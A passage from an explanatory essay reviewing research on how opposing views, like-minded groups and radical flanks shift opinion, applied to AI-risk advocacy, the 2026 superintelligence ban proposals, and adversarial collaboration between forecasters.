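The people who read two economists' comments in Koehler's experiment probably had no strong view about carbon taxes, but Ruth's neighbours already believe that the dam is dangerous. Someone who argues that it is safe may persuade them, have no effect or make them more convinced of the danger. Verdon's plan to polarize the technology industry so that its two sides could later converge also depended on how committed people react to an opponent. Researchers have tested such reactions mostly on Americans who disagree about the death penalty, gun laws or party politics.

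### Mixed evidence about the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, recruited 48 students with firm views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred crime and the other finding that it did not. They read each study's result, then a description of its method with criticisms, and rated how well the study had been done on a scale from −8 to 8.

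Students who supported the death penalty rated the quality of the favourable study 1.5 on average and the unfavourable one −1.6, while opponents rated them −2.1 and −0.3. This is biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence more kindly when it fits what one already believes. By their own account, supporters had moved 1.5 points further in favour since the start and opponents 1.7 points further against, so the same evidence seemed to have pushed the two groups further apart.

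Later researchers accepted the bias but doubted that the students had really become more extreme, because the students had estimated their own change and there was no comparison group that read something else. The students' first reactions also fit the theory poorly. After seeing only a study's result, both camps said their views had moved toward it. They diverged after reading about the methods, which gave each side grounds to criticize the study it disliked.

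Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, ran four more studies and again found polarization in the changes people reported in their views on capital punishment. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, pointed out that "polarization" covered two different changes. Some people move from a moderate position to an extreme one. Others start with no position and reach a moderate one after reading the evidence, which is closer to making up their minds. They found that mixed evidence sometimes makes moderate people extreme, but not often.

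Even a real divergence doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that people who evaluate evidence without bias can still move further apart in their views. Suppose Ruth's committee learns that the engineers have ordered extra inspections of the dam. A neighbour who thinks the engineers are careful will conclude that the problem is under control. Another, who thinks they hide problems for as long as they can, will conclude that things are worse than she feared. Both conclusions are sensible, given what each neighbour already believed about the engineers.

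The most direct test was Guess and Coppock's *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018). It randomly assigned 686 people, nearly all with clear views on the death penalty, to read two invented studies that both supported deterrence, both contradicted it, were both inconclusive, or were a combination of these. On a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence, people who read two favourable studies ended about one point higher than people who read two unfavourable ones, and the difference was about the same for supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the death penalty itself also moved in the direction of the evidence, but less, by 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents.

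For 118 of these people, the experiment exactly copied the 1979 one. Guess and Coppock (2020) report in an appendix that the 1979 pattern returned. Supporters said they had moved 2.6 points further in favour, and opponents said 3.1 points further against. But the final opinions of these 118 were not significantly more spread out than those of people who had read two inconclusive studies. People who say an argument has only hardened their view may be describing how much they disliked it.

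### A month of the other party's tweets

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) tested opposition much closer to real politics than the mild kind presented by two invented studies on a results card. In October 2017 they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They used each person's answers to ten policy statements to place them on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

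A week later the researchers offered some of these people, chosen at random, $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and non-profits on the other side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets and naming an animal whose picture the account had posted and then deleted. About 65% of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans accepted. At the end of the month everyone answered the policy questions again.

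| Change compared with people who got no offer, on the seven-point scale | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who got the offer | 0.02 more liberal | 0.12 more conservative |
| Those who followed the account all month | 0.04 more liberal | 0.19 more conservative |
| Those who answered every weekly question correctly | 0.14 more liberal | 0.60 more conservative |

The changes among Republicans were statistically significant, and those among Democrats were not. Each row of the table takes the same overall difference and attributes it to a smaller number of people, assuming that the offer affected only those who paid attention, so the rows are not separate pieces of evidence. The largest figure is based on 53 Republicans. The safest reading is that a month of liberal tweets made Republicans slightly more conservative, and that neither party moved toward the other.

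Bail and colleagues could not tell why. The Republicans may have reacted to liberal opinions, but they also saw more political messages of any kind, and more messages from women and members of ethnic minorities. The accounts also belonged to prominent people, who tend to be more partisan than ordinary voters and were mostly addressing their own supporters rather than trying to persuade Republicans. Similarly, an opponent of e/acc who came across one of Verdon's posts was reading something written mostly for its supporters. Ruth, by contrast, speaks to her neighbours directly, and they can answer her.

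### Looking for a general backfire effect

By 2018 many people believed that contradicting partisans usually makes them hold their views more firmly. One influential source was an experiment that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published in 2010. They gave people mock news articles with corrections of political falsehoods, and some became surer of the falsehood, for instance about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. This became known as the backfire effect.

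The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tried to reproduce the backfire effect. According to Guess and Coppock, Wood and Porter ran 36 versions of the experiment on different issues and found a backfire in only one. In an interview with Poynter (2016), they said that people across the political spectrum generally moved at least some of the way toward the facts. Partisanship still mattered, since people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other side.

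Guess and Coppock looked for the effect in opinions as well as facts. About ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. Some saw invented statistics suggesting that gun laws save lives, some saw statistics suggesting the opposite, and some saw none. In another experiment, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Two videos against raising it lowered the wage that supporters of an increase wanted by about $1.70 an hour.

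Across these two experiments and the one on the death penalty, Guess and Coppock estimated 24 effects on people who already agreed or disagreed with the material. Of these estimates, 23 were in the direction of the information, though many were too small to distinguish from zero. The effects in the minimum wage and death penalty experiments had weakened but not disappeared ten days later. These are averages, so a few people may have moved the other way.

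These results are compatible with the one from Twitter, because reading an academic finding once, in private, is quite different from receiving 24 partisan messages a day. Guess and Coppock speculated that evidence might still drive people apart where the two sides routinely insult each other. A speaker who brings a committee new evidence can reasonably expect members to move slightly toward it, but the best evidence is that filling opponents' feeds with one's own side's messages will move at least some of them slightly away.

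### Feeds with less of one's own side

A one-sided feed can be balanced by showing people more posts from the other side or fewer from their own. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested showing fewer, with Facebook's cooperation, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. In 2020, about half of the typical American user's feed came from friends, pages and groups with similar politics, and 15% came from sources on the other side. For three months around that year's presidential election, the researchers reduced the like-minded posts shown to some of their 23,377 participants.

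The share of like-minded content fell from 54% to 36%. Most of what replaced it was politically neutral, and content from the other side rose only from 21% to 28%. Participants saw slightly less incivility and less content from accounts that repeatedly posted misinformation. But their attitudes didn't detectably change on any of eight measures, including how extreme their opinions were and how much they disliked the other party. The experiment was large enough to rule out all but small effects. Participants also became more likely to click on or share the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the treatment.

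Nyhan and colleagues warned that removing like-minded posts may not reverse the effects of years of seeing them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found this kind of asymmetry on X (formerly Twitter). In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either the platform's algorithmic one or a plain chronological one. The algorithm promoted conservative content. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative in their views on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, with a small but clear overall shift of 0.12 standard deviations. People who switched the other way did not become more liberal.

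This probably happened because the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after they stopped using the algorithm. So a stream of posts from one side can shift opinion, and stopping the stream doesn't shift it back. That is a problem for anyone who plans to push hard for a while and then ease off, as Verdon said he was doing in 2026.

### Disagreement and dislike

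The X experiment also found that people's opinions changed while their feelings about the two parties did not. Political scientists distinguish polarization of opinion, in which the camps' views on the issues move apart, from affective polarization, in which the camps come to dislike and distrust each other more. They often measure dislike with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The two kinds of polarization can occur together or separately.

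Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, changed how much hostility people saw. *Science* published the work in 2025. They wrote a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing, for example, contempt for the other party, support for political violence or opposition to compromise. During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 American users of X installed it for ten days, the first three of which were a baseline. The extension then moved such posts far down the feed for some users and added more of them for others.

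People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than those whose feeds stayed the same, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan dislike in America. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while reading, but this effect didn't last until the final survey.

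The added posts matched the participants' own politics. Hostility from their own side had made them colder toward the other side, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to an opponent's insults. It is relevant to a movement like e/acc, though. When Verdon called worried people's outlook a "mind virus", his followers were in much the same position as the participants who saw extra hostile posts.

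Changing what people see can reduce their dislike of the other side, but the gains so far are small. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 people used a browser extension for about six months around the 2024 election. The extension either left their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds alone or applied one of five new ranking methods. Taken together, the new methods narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees. They didn't increase empathy for the other side, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

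Two of the five methods had a clear effect when analysed separately. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and reasoning, and moved down insults and outrage. The other inserted news from credible outlets with varied politics. A third method showed people posts that broke political stereotypes, such as a liberal defending a typically conservative view. It comes closest to testing the hope that someone who argues against type will be heard, but its effect wasn't clear when analysed separately.

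The tone of what people read therefore affects dislike, while its content and amount seem to have more effect on opinions. None of these experiments compared a polite moderate with a polite extremist, so they don't show how an extreme position affects people when its defender is civil. The Toulouse experiment doesn't settle this either, because its subjects didn't know that anyone was trying to change their views. On this evidence, an insulting opponent mainly risks increasing dislike. An opponent who is extreme but not insulting may persuade some people, and may also push some partisans slightly the other way, as the prominent liberals on Twitter seem to have done.

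The evidence on simply exposing people to opposing views is mixed. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026), a mathematical study of how opinions spread, cites a field experiment in which seeing opposing views reduced dislike, and notes that controlled experiments have found little evidence that people move away from views they hear. In the study's own model, contact between hostile camps can push them further apart, but the model assumes that people recoil from the other side, which the experiments have largely not confirmed.

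### Why like-minded groups drift outward

Even if meeting opponents changes people little, a group has good reason to include some. Without them, people who lean the same way usually lean further that way after discussing a question. Psychologists call this group polarization, and Myers and Twenge, in *Social Psychology*, observe that many conflicts grow as people on both sides talk mostly with like-minded others. The name is slightly misleading, because the group's members may end up closer to each other even as the group as a whole becomes more extreme.

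One cause is the arguments that members exchange. Suppose each of Ruth's nine neighbours knows two reasons to worry about the dam and one reason not to. The worrying reasons are all different, but everyone has the same reassuring one, that the dam has stood for eighty years. If everyone shares what they know at the meeting, each will leave with eighteen reasons to worry and still only one not to. Each has learned something, and nobody has been dishonest or given in to pressure. But if all nine have been reading the same alarmist newspaper, the eighteen reasons are a poor sample of the facts about the dam, and the neighbours will now be surer than those facts justify.

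The other cause is comparison. People like to think they hold a group's values at least as strongly as its average member does. A neighbour who puts the risk at 50% may assume the others say 40% and consider herself properly concerned. At the meeting she finds everybody says 50%, which makes her typical, so she raises her estimate to 60%. If several people do the same, the average rises even though nobody has offered a new fact.

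*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes a British experiment in which Hobolt and colleagues had a representative sample of people discuss immigration policy in groups over Zoom. Some groups shared a political outlook, and others mixed two. The like-minded groups ended up more polarized than the mixed ones, both in their opinions on the policy and in their feelings about the other side.

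An opposing voice can interfere with both causes. A group can correct its pool of arguments by hearing the missing reasons, and it matters little who supplies them or why. If Ruth explains the new drainage works, her neighbours will have more than one reason not to worry, even if they know that the chair asked her to find some. Comparison, however, depends on where members think sensible people stand. They learn this when Ruth gives her honest 10%, but not when an appointed advocate argues a case.

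If she pretended her estimate was 1%, she would also widen the range of opinion in the room, but she would give her neighbours a false example of a sensible person who holds that view. People at 50% might also find the estimate absurd and then compare themselves only with each other.

### An evening with a worried speaker

There is much less evidence on how argument affects people's credences about AI risk. One small study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about advanced AI, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then spent 35 minutes answering objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, who had collected them from colleagues and people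 working on AI safety. The audience asked questions afterward.

People answered the extinction question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers before and after the event, with the added assumption that companies develop AI largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to 60–80%. More than half didn't change their answer, 29 raised it, and 6 lowered it.

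The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject. The average changes in the table are based on the midpoint of each answer's range.

| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
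| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing before. The four groups started from similar estimates, so the newcomers were not catching up with people who already worried more. This pattern is what one would expect if the arguments caused most of the change. An argument can change the view of someone who hasn't heard it, but a person who has heard it several times has usually taken it into account already. After about an hour, newcomers were also more confident in their answers, by an average of 0.8 on a five-point scale.

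The evidence for the fall among experts is much weaker than the evidence for the rise among newcomers. The fall comes from two people out of ten, and if the direction of each change had been random, both would have gone down a quarter of the time. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with objections, such as that language models may be well placed to understand human goals because they learn from human writing. That is plausible, but self-described experts may simply have firmer opinions.

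The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of the talk from those of the objections or the pressure people may feel to agree with a speaker they have just heard. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. Before the talk, 93% of those surveyed already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 poll of American voters. People who leaned toward worry became more worried after listening to someone more worried than they were. This resembles group polarization, but a good argument could have produced the same result.

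Kestin came closest to being a counterweight in the study. The audience could see that his role was to raise objections, and he didn't have to pretend to believe them. But every participant heard him, so nobody knows how much further the estimates would have risen without him, or whether a sceptic who sincerely put the risk at 5% would have held them down more. The researchers also didn't survey the audience again later. In Guess and Coppock's experiments, the effects had already shrunk after ten days.

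## Taking an extreme position to make a moderate one look reasonable

Ruth says 1% because she hopes her neighbours will end up near 10%. Other people take an extreme position expecting listeners to reject it and settle for a milder one. Suppose a member of the dam committee wants a full repair, which the others think excessive. He persuades a friend to demand that the town drain the reservoir by Friday. Next to that demand, a full repair may look sensible. But the others may also decide that people who worry about the dam are cranks, and vote to do nothing.

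People who favour this tactic usually explain it with the Overton window, the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. The idea comes from Joseph Overton, who worked at a free-market think tank in Michigan in the 1990s. Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* quotes the think tank's explanation that politicians can't support any policy they want whenever they want. Overton wanted think tanks to argue for unrealistic ideas until the public came round to them. The article prefers advocates who find out what politicians can already do, such as whoever worked out that existing laws gave President Biden powers few people knew about.

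Overton's idea is that a policy becomes acceptable as people are won over to it. It doesn't follow that demanding a policy most people reject will make them like a milder one. Sociologists study that possibility as the radical flank effect, the change in support for moderates caused by radicals on the same side.

### Contrast and association

Radicals could raise or lower support for moderates. They could raise it through contrast, where people judge the moderates against the radicals, so a repair looks modest to someone who has just heard about draining the reservoir. They could lower it through association, where dislike of the radicals spreads to everyone who seems to be on their side.

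The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in 1984 after studying donations to American civil rights organisations. According to Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, he found that white donors gave more to moderate organisations such as the NAACP when more radical Black organisations were active in the 1960s. But history alone can't show that the radicals caused the increase. Radicals may turn to extreme tactics because moderates are already winning public attention, in which case radical activity and support for moderates would rise together even if the radicals didn't help the moderates.

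*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested the effect. In the first, 1,116 Americans read about two animal rights groups. Depending on the version they read, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animal products. Its methods were either marches and teach-ins or blocking traffic, throwing blood and entrails over delivery trucks and sometimes advocating violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations against cruelty to farm animals, and rated their support for it on a scale from 1 to 7.

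| The first group had | Support for the first group | Support for the peaceful second group |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics | 3.94 | 5.01 |
| Radical tactics | 2.99 | 5.25 |
| Moderate aims | 4.46 | 5.11 |
| Radical aims | 2.53 | 5.15 |

Radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by almost a full point and raised support for the moderates by a quarter of a point. Radical aims lowered support for the radical group by nearly two points and didn't detectably raise support for the moderates. The moderates' gain from radical tactics is about 0.14 standard deviations, so if you picked one person who had read about radical tactics and one who hadn't, the first would support the moderates more strongly about 54% of the time.

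The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about climate change. The radical tactics were to damage fossil fuel companies' property and throw stones at their employees' cars. These tactics raised support for the moderate group from 69 to 73 out of 100, again about 0.14 standard deviations. The radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, instead of phasing them out of cars and buildings over fifteen years. It had no significant effect on any measure of support for the moderates. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public learns more from what activists do than from what they say they want.

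Contrast seems to explain the gain, since people thought the moderate group's tactics were less radical after reading about the stone-throwers. But there was also a hint that the moderates suffered by association, because the remaining effect of radical tactics was negative once the researchers controlled for how popular people thought the moderates were.

The design of the experiments also made a contrast effect more likely. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, and nobody tried to convince them that the groups were really one. Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) point out in *Do Words Matter?* that people often read about a single protest, with no moderate group for comparison.

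### Replications and disagreements

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found a larger effect in *The Radical Flank*. In their first experiment, people read about two groups protesting against a university's decision to serve less sustainable food. When one group harassed people and injured a security guard, support for the other, peaceful group was 4.12 out of 7, compared with 3.36 when both were peaceful, a difference of half a standard deviation.

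Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the comparison with 127 Americans and found a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. With so few people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.3 to a gain of 0.4 standard deviations. The replication is evidence against an effect as large as the original, but it provides almost no evidence about one as small as Simpson's.

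Studies also disagree about whether extreme protest damages the cause itself. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reported that more extreme tactics reduced people's support for a movement, and that in five of six experiments this reaction also lowered support for the movement's central cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two newer studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme protest turned people against the activists but not against the wider climate movement. Simpson and colleagues also found no damage to the wider cause.

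A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen found that radicals usually do change support for moderates, and that many studies show a gain. The University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics* quotes the review's main qualification, that when radicals use violence "a negative radical flank effect seems more likely". This is hard to reconcile with the experiment involving the injured security guard, where the injury seemed to help the moderates in the original study, though perhaps not in the replication.

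### When real activists block roads

In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil spent most of a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, knew the dates in advance and had the pollster YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most also tended to be those whose support for Friends of the Earth had grown most. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

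The United Nations climate conference took place during the same fortnight, so people who followed the news closely would have heard more about both the conference and the blockade, and might have warmed to Friends of the Earth because of the conference. Social Change Lab replies that support for climate policies should then also have grown with awareness of Just Stop Oil, and it didn't. This makes the conference a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The survey also asked about both organisations together, which encourages respondents to make the comparison that produces contrast. There were also signs of polarization. Among people who were cool towards Friends of the Earth, support for climate policies tended to fall as awareness of Just Stop Oil grew.

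Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) followed the effect for longer in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, and found a clearer version of the same split. They used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments by their attitude to Fridays for Future, which organises authorised marches. They then checked how that attitude changed after coverage of Last Generation, whose members block roads. The table shows how the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future changed with every ten extra articles about Last Generation in the previous thirty days.

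| Ten more articles about | Comments at left-leaning outlets | Comments at right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Fridays for Future | 10% lower | 4% higher |
| Last Generation | 7% higher | 5% lower |

So the radicals helped the moderates among readers who were already sympathetic and hurt them among those who weren't. Over longer periods the benefit disappeared. At left-leaning outlets, support for Fridays for Future grew half as much per hundred articles about Last Generation as per hundred articles about Fridays for Future itself. People who comment on news stories are not typical readers, and other events could have moved opinion, but the study covers real groups over several years.

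Opponents can also deliberately associate a moderate group with an extreme one. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, note that a Conservative energy secretary called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". The group demanded that Britain stop licensing new oil and gas projects, a policy Labour also favoured. When the researchers surveyed 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could state its demand fairly accurately.

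Berglund and colleagues found no sign that the group had turned the public or policymakers against cutting emissions, though the government cited it to justify harsher protest laws. Only 16% of the public viewed the group favourably. The researchers write that "the jury is still out" on whether it helped or hurt the rest of the climate movement.

### Bans and smaller rules for AI

Campaigners who worry about AI also divide into radicals and moderates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to agree to halt the race towards superintelligence, and the campaign group PauseAI wants development to stop until it is safe. Other organisations ask for less, such as rules requiring companies to let outsiders test their models and to report serious accidents. The radicals may make the moderates look reasonable, but that isn't certain.

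The experiments give little reason to expect that calls to ban superintelligence will help more moderate AI safety groups. Both camps write reports, lobby politicians and give interviews, so they differ mostly in their aims, and radical aims did nothing for the moderates in either of Simpson's experiments. Demanding a ban on superintelligence is much more like demanding an end to fossil fuels within a year than like throwing stones. The small group Stop AI, whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, is closer to the radicals who had an effect. But the German results suggest that Stop AI would help the moderates among people who already worry about AI and hurt them among people who don't.

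Simon Lermen, who works on AI safety, thinks a moderate position can also make a more extreme one look unreasonable. In *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* he imagines three people exploring a cave for treasure as stones begin to fall. One wants to go deeper, arguing that people have always predicted cave collapses. Another wants to leave at once. The third, a moderate, proposes helmets and slower progress, and tells the others not to let "cave doomers" distract them. When a big rock falls, which might have been the moment to turn back, the moderate finally persuades the reckless explorer to put on a helmet. Lermen argues that the moderate's proposal makes leaving the cave the radical option, although it may be the sensible one.

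The story contains two complaints. The first is that helmets don't help if the roof comes down. That is true however reasonable people think leaving is, but it matters only if the roof is going to collapse. If the main danger is loose stones, the moderate is right. The second complaint, that moderates make radicals look worse, is a claim about perception that researchers could test. Simpson's experiments couldn't test it because people rated the radical group before reading about the moderate one. Reversing the order would show whether moderates have the effect Lermen fears.

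Even if he is right, it isn't clear what a moderate should do. Someone who thinks testing rules are the best policy can't be expected to call for a ban just to make other people's ban look less extreme. That would be counterweighting again. But moderates can avoid the sneer about doomers, which does nothing to support the case for helmets.

### Sincere and tactical extremity

A flank effect can occur without anyone exaggerating. The people in Simpson's experiments knew what the activists did and demanded but not what they privately thought, so a sincere radical would have had the same effect as a pretended one. Pretending therefore adds little where sincere radicals already exist, and it misleads listeners in the same ways as Ruth's 1%.

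The best-known radicals in the AI debate insist that they are sincere. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. They add, "We are not exaggerating for effect." In his essay *A Case for Courage, When Speaking of AI Danger* (2025), Soares urged people who share the worry, including those who work in policy, to say so plainly. He argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so a speaker who sounds embarrassed by a concern leads them to dismiss it.

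Someone exaggerating for tactical reasons would also deny it, so the two men's conduct is better evidence than their denials. Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 open letter asking for an AI pause because he thought it asked for too little. Public concern about AI has grown a great deal since then, but neither man has softened his position or declared that the time for synthesis has come, as Verdon did for e/acc. Their behaviour fits sincere belief much better than tactical exaggeration, though it doesn't show that the belief is right.

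### Saying less than one believes

Some people who fear AI have done the opposite of Ruth and described the danger as smaller than they think it is. They expect that people would not listen to the full claim, and that a milder one will make people more willing to accept it later.

In *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, David Manheim (Davidmanheim, 2026) argues that effective altruists' caution in discussing extinction failed to change what the public would accept. By his account, many of them spent years emphasising nearer harms and saying "global catastrophes" when they meant extinction, and he admits having blurred the two himself. Then AI advanced, the public became interested almost overnight, and prominent outsiders began talking about extinction without any of the careful preparation. The movement's caution, he says, had left its public statements vaguer than its members'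 beliefs just when people wanted to hear them.

He argues that people generally can't predict the effects of such manoeuvres well enough to plan them. You would have to know how allies, opponents and journalists will react to the manoeuvre and to each other's reactions, while many of them are trying to manipulate opinion too. People overestimate their skill at this because they remember the few campaigns that seem to have worked and never hear about the rest. He makes an exception for cases with a well-defined audience and quick feedback, such as a series of lawsuits that builds up to a large claim.

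He cites "Defund the Police" as a case where the extreme version of the tactic failed. After the murder of George Floyd in 2020, some activists hoped the slogan would make smaller reforms look moderate. Republicans instead attributed it to Democrats in general, and moderate Democrats spent two years distancing themselves from a position most of them had never held. He thinks the reforms were hurt by their association with the slogan.

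Both stories are plausible, but he warns that a change in opinion is easy to explain after it has happened, and this applies to his own examples. Nobody knows how police reform would have fared without the slogan, or whether AI safety would have been better or worse off in 2023 if its advocates had talked about extinction for the previous decade. He concedes that much of the credibility they built up in those years seems to have helped.

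One reader questioned whether anyone can tell a tactical position from a sincere one. A person might believe that the police deserve to lose their funding, and think that asking for milder reform would misrepresent that belief. People will call the slogan "defund the police" honest or a ploy depending on whether they agree with it, so the reader thought it more useful to argue about the policy. Manheim answered that some of the slogan's defenders had openly said they chose it to start a conversation that milder words hadn't. He also said he had been present when senior effective altruists discussed shifting the Overton window on AI risk. The reader pointed out that people who weren't in the room can't check that.

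The tactic does harm whether or not it works, because suspicion of some speakers spreads to the rest, as it did from Ruth to Amos. Some listeners will then assume that a mild statement hides an extreme view, and others that an extreme statement is an opening bid.

Another reader recalled an effective altruist's advice to stay away from an event with British policymakers because the reader's views sounded too crazy. Manheim didn't think the advice was obviously wrong. When Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a halt to AI development in 2023, people laughed about the article at a White House press briefing. Manheim thinks this didn't harm Yudkowsky, who wasn't trying to stay on good terms with officials, but he thinks an analyst at a policy institute should not have written the same piece. He advises people who can't risk stating their views to say they won't discuss the subject, rather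 than say something they don't believe.

Moderates can defend small requests on better grounds than tact. Some advocates in Washington argue that a small rule is worth having in its own right and makes the next request smaller, whereas an extreme proposal can make everybody associated with it look unreasonable. An advocate can pursue small rules while saying openly that they are not enough. Many moderates, such as someone who puts the risk at 5% and asks for testing rules, aren't softening their views at all. Manheim stresses that people in the movement always differed widely about how likely catastrophe was, and that a false appearance of consensus hid this.

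Soares's talk at Harvard is some evidence that plain speaking persuades newcomers who are willing to listen. No similar study has tested a softened version of the argument on the same kind of audience, so both sides of the dispute over candour and tact rely mostly on anecdotes.

### The ban proposals of 2026

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. In early December, Sanders again called for a pause and a full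 ban in a Senate speech, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026).

Less drastic proposals were also before Congress by then. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three is law either.

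The proposed ban may have made blocking individual models look like a compromise, as the flank effect would predict. It may instead have made all regulation of AI look extreme, as association would predict, and that could be why nothing has passed. The events fit both explanations. They also fit the view that the ban made no difference, since AI's rapid progress gave legislators reason enough to act and Congress often takes years to pass anything. Casar may have opened with a large demand so that he could retreat to a smaller one, or he may just have decided that the smaller one had a better chance.

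Nobody seems to have tested which of these is right, though it would not be hard. Pollsters could tell a random half of voters about the ban, then ask all of them what they think of the MONITOR Act. To resemble politics more closely than Simpson's experiments did, they would need to wait a few weeks before asking, and show some voters an advertisement claiming that both bills come from the same people.

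## Forecasters who disagreed about AI risk and worked together

In April 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, paid 22 people with opposite views on the danger of AI to argue with each other. For two months they looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The institute had picked people who already disagreed, so nobody had to argue for a view they didn't hold.

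This was an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree design together to find or test what divides them. Psychologists developed the method for much smaller disputes.

### Opponents who design the test together

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had come to think that journal disputes seldom settled anything when a critic attacked a finding, its author replied and the critic answered the reply. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) proposed that the two sides agree on an experiment beforehand and run it with a neutral arbiter, and they tried this on a dispute about an imaginary woman called Linda.

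Kahneman and Tversky described Linda as outspoken and concerned about discrimination. Many people judged her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig believed that people stop making this mistake when asked about numbers, such as how many of a hundred women like Linda are bank tellers. He also suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as the two groups added together, and proposed clearer wordings.

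With Barbara Mellers as arbiter, Hertwig and Kahneman ran three experiments. Asking for numbers didn't remove the mistake by itself. Hertwig's wordings did, but only once the experimenters dropped the unrelated descriptions that usually surround the two that matter. The two researchers still interpreted the results differently, though they no longer disagreed about what the results were.

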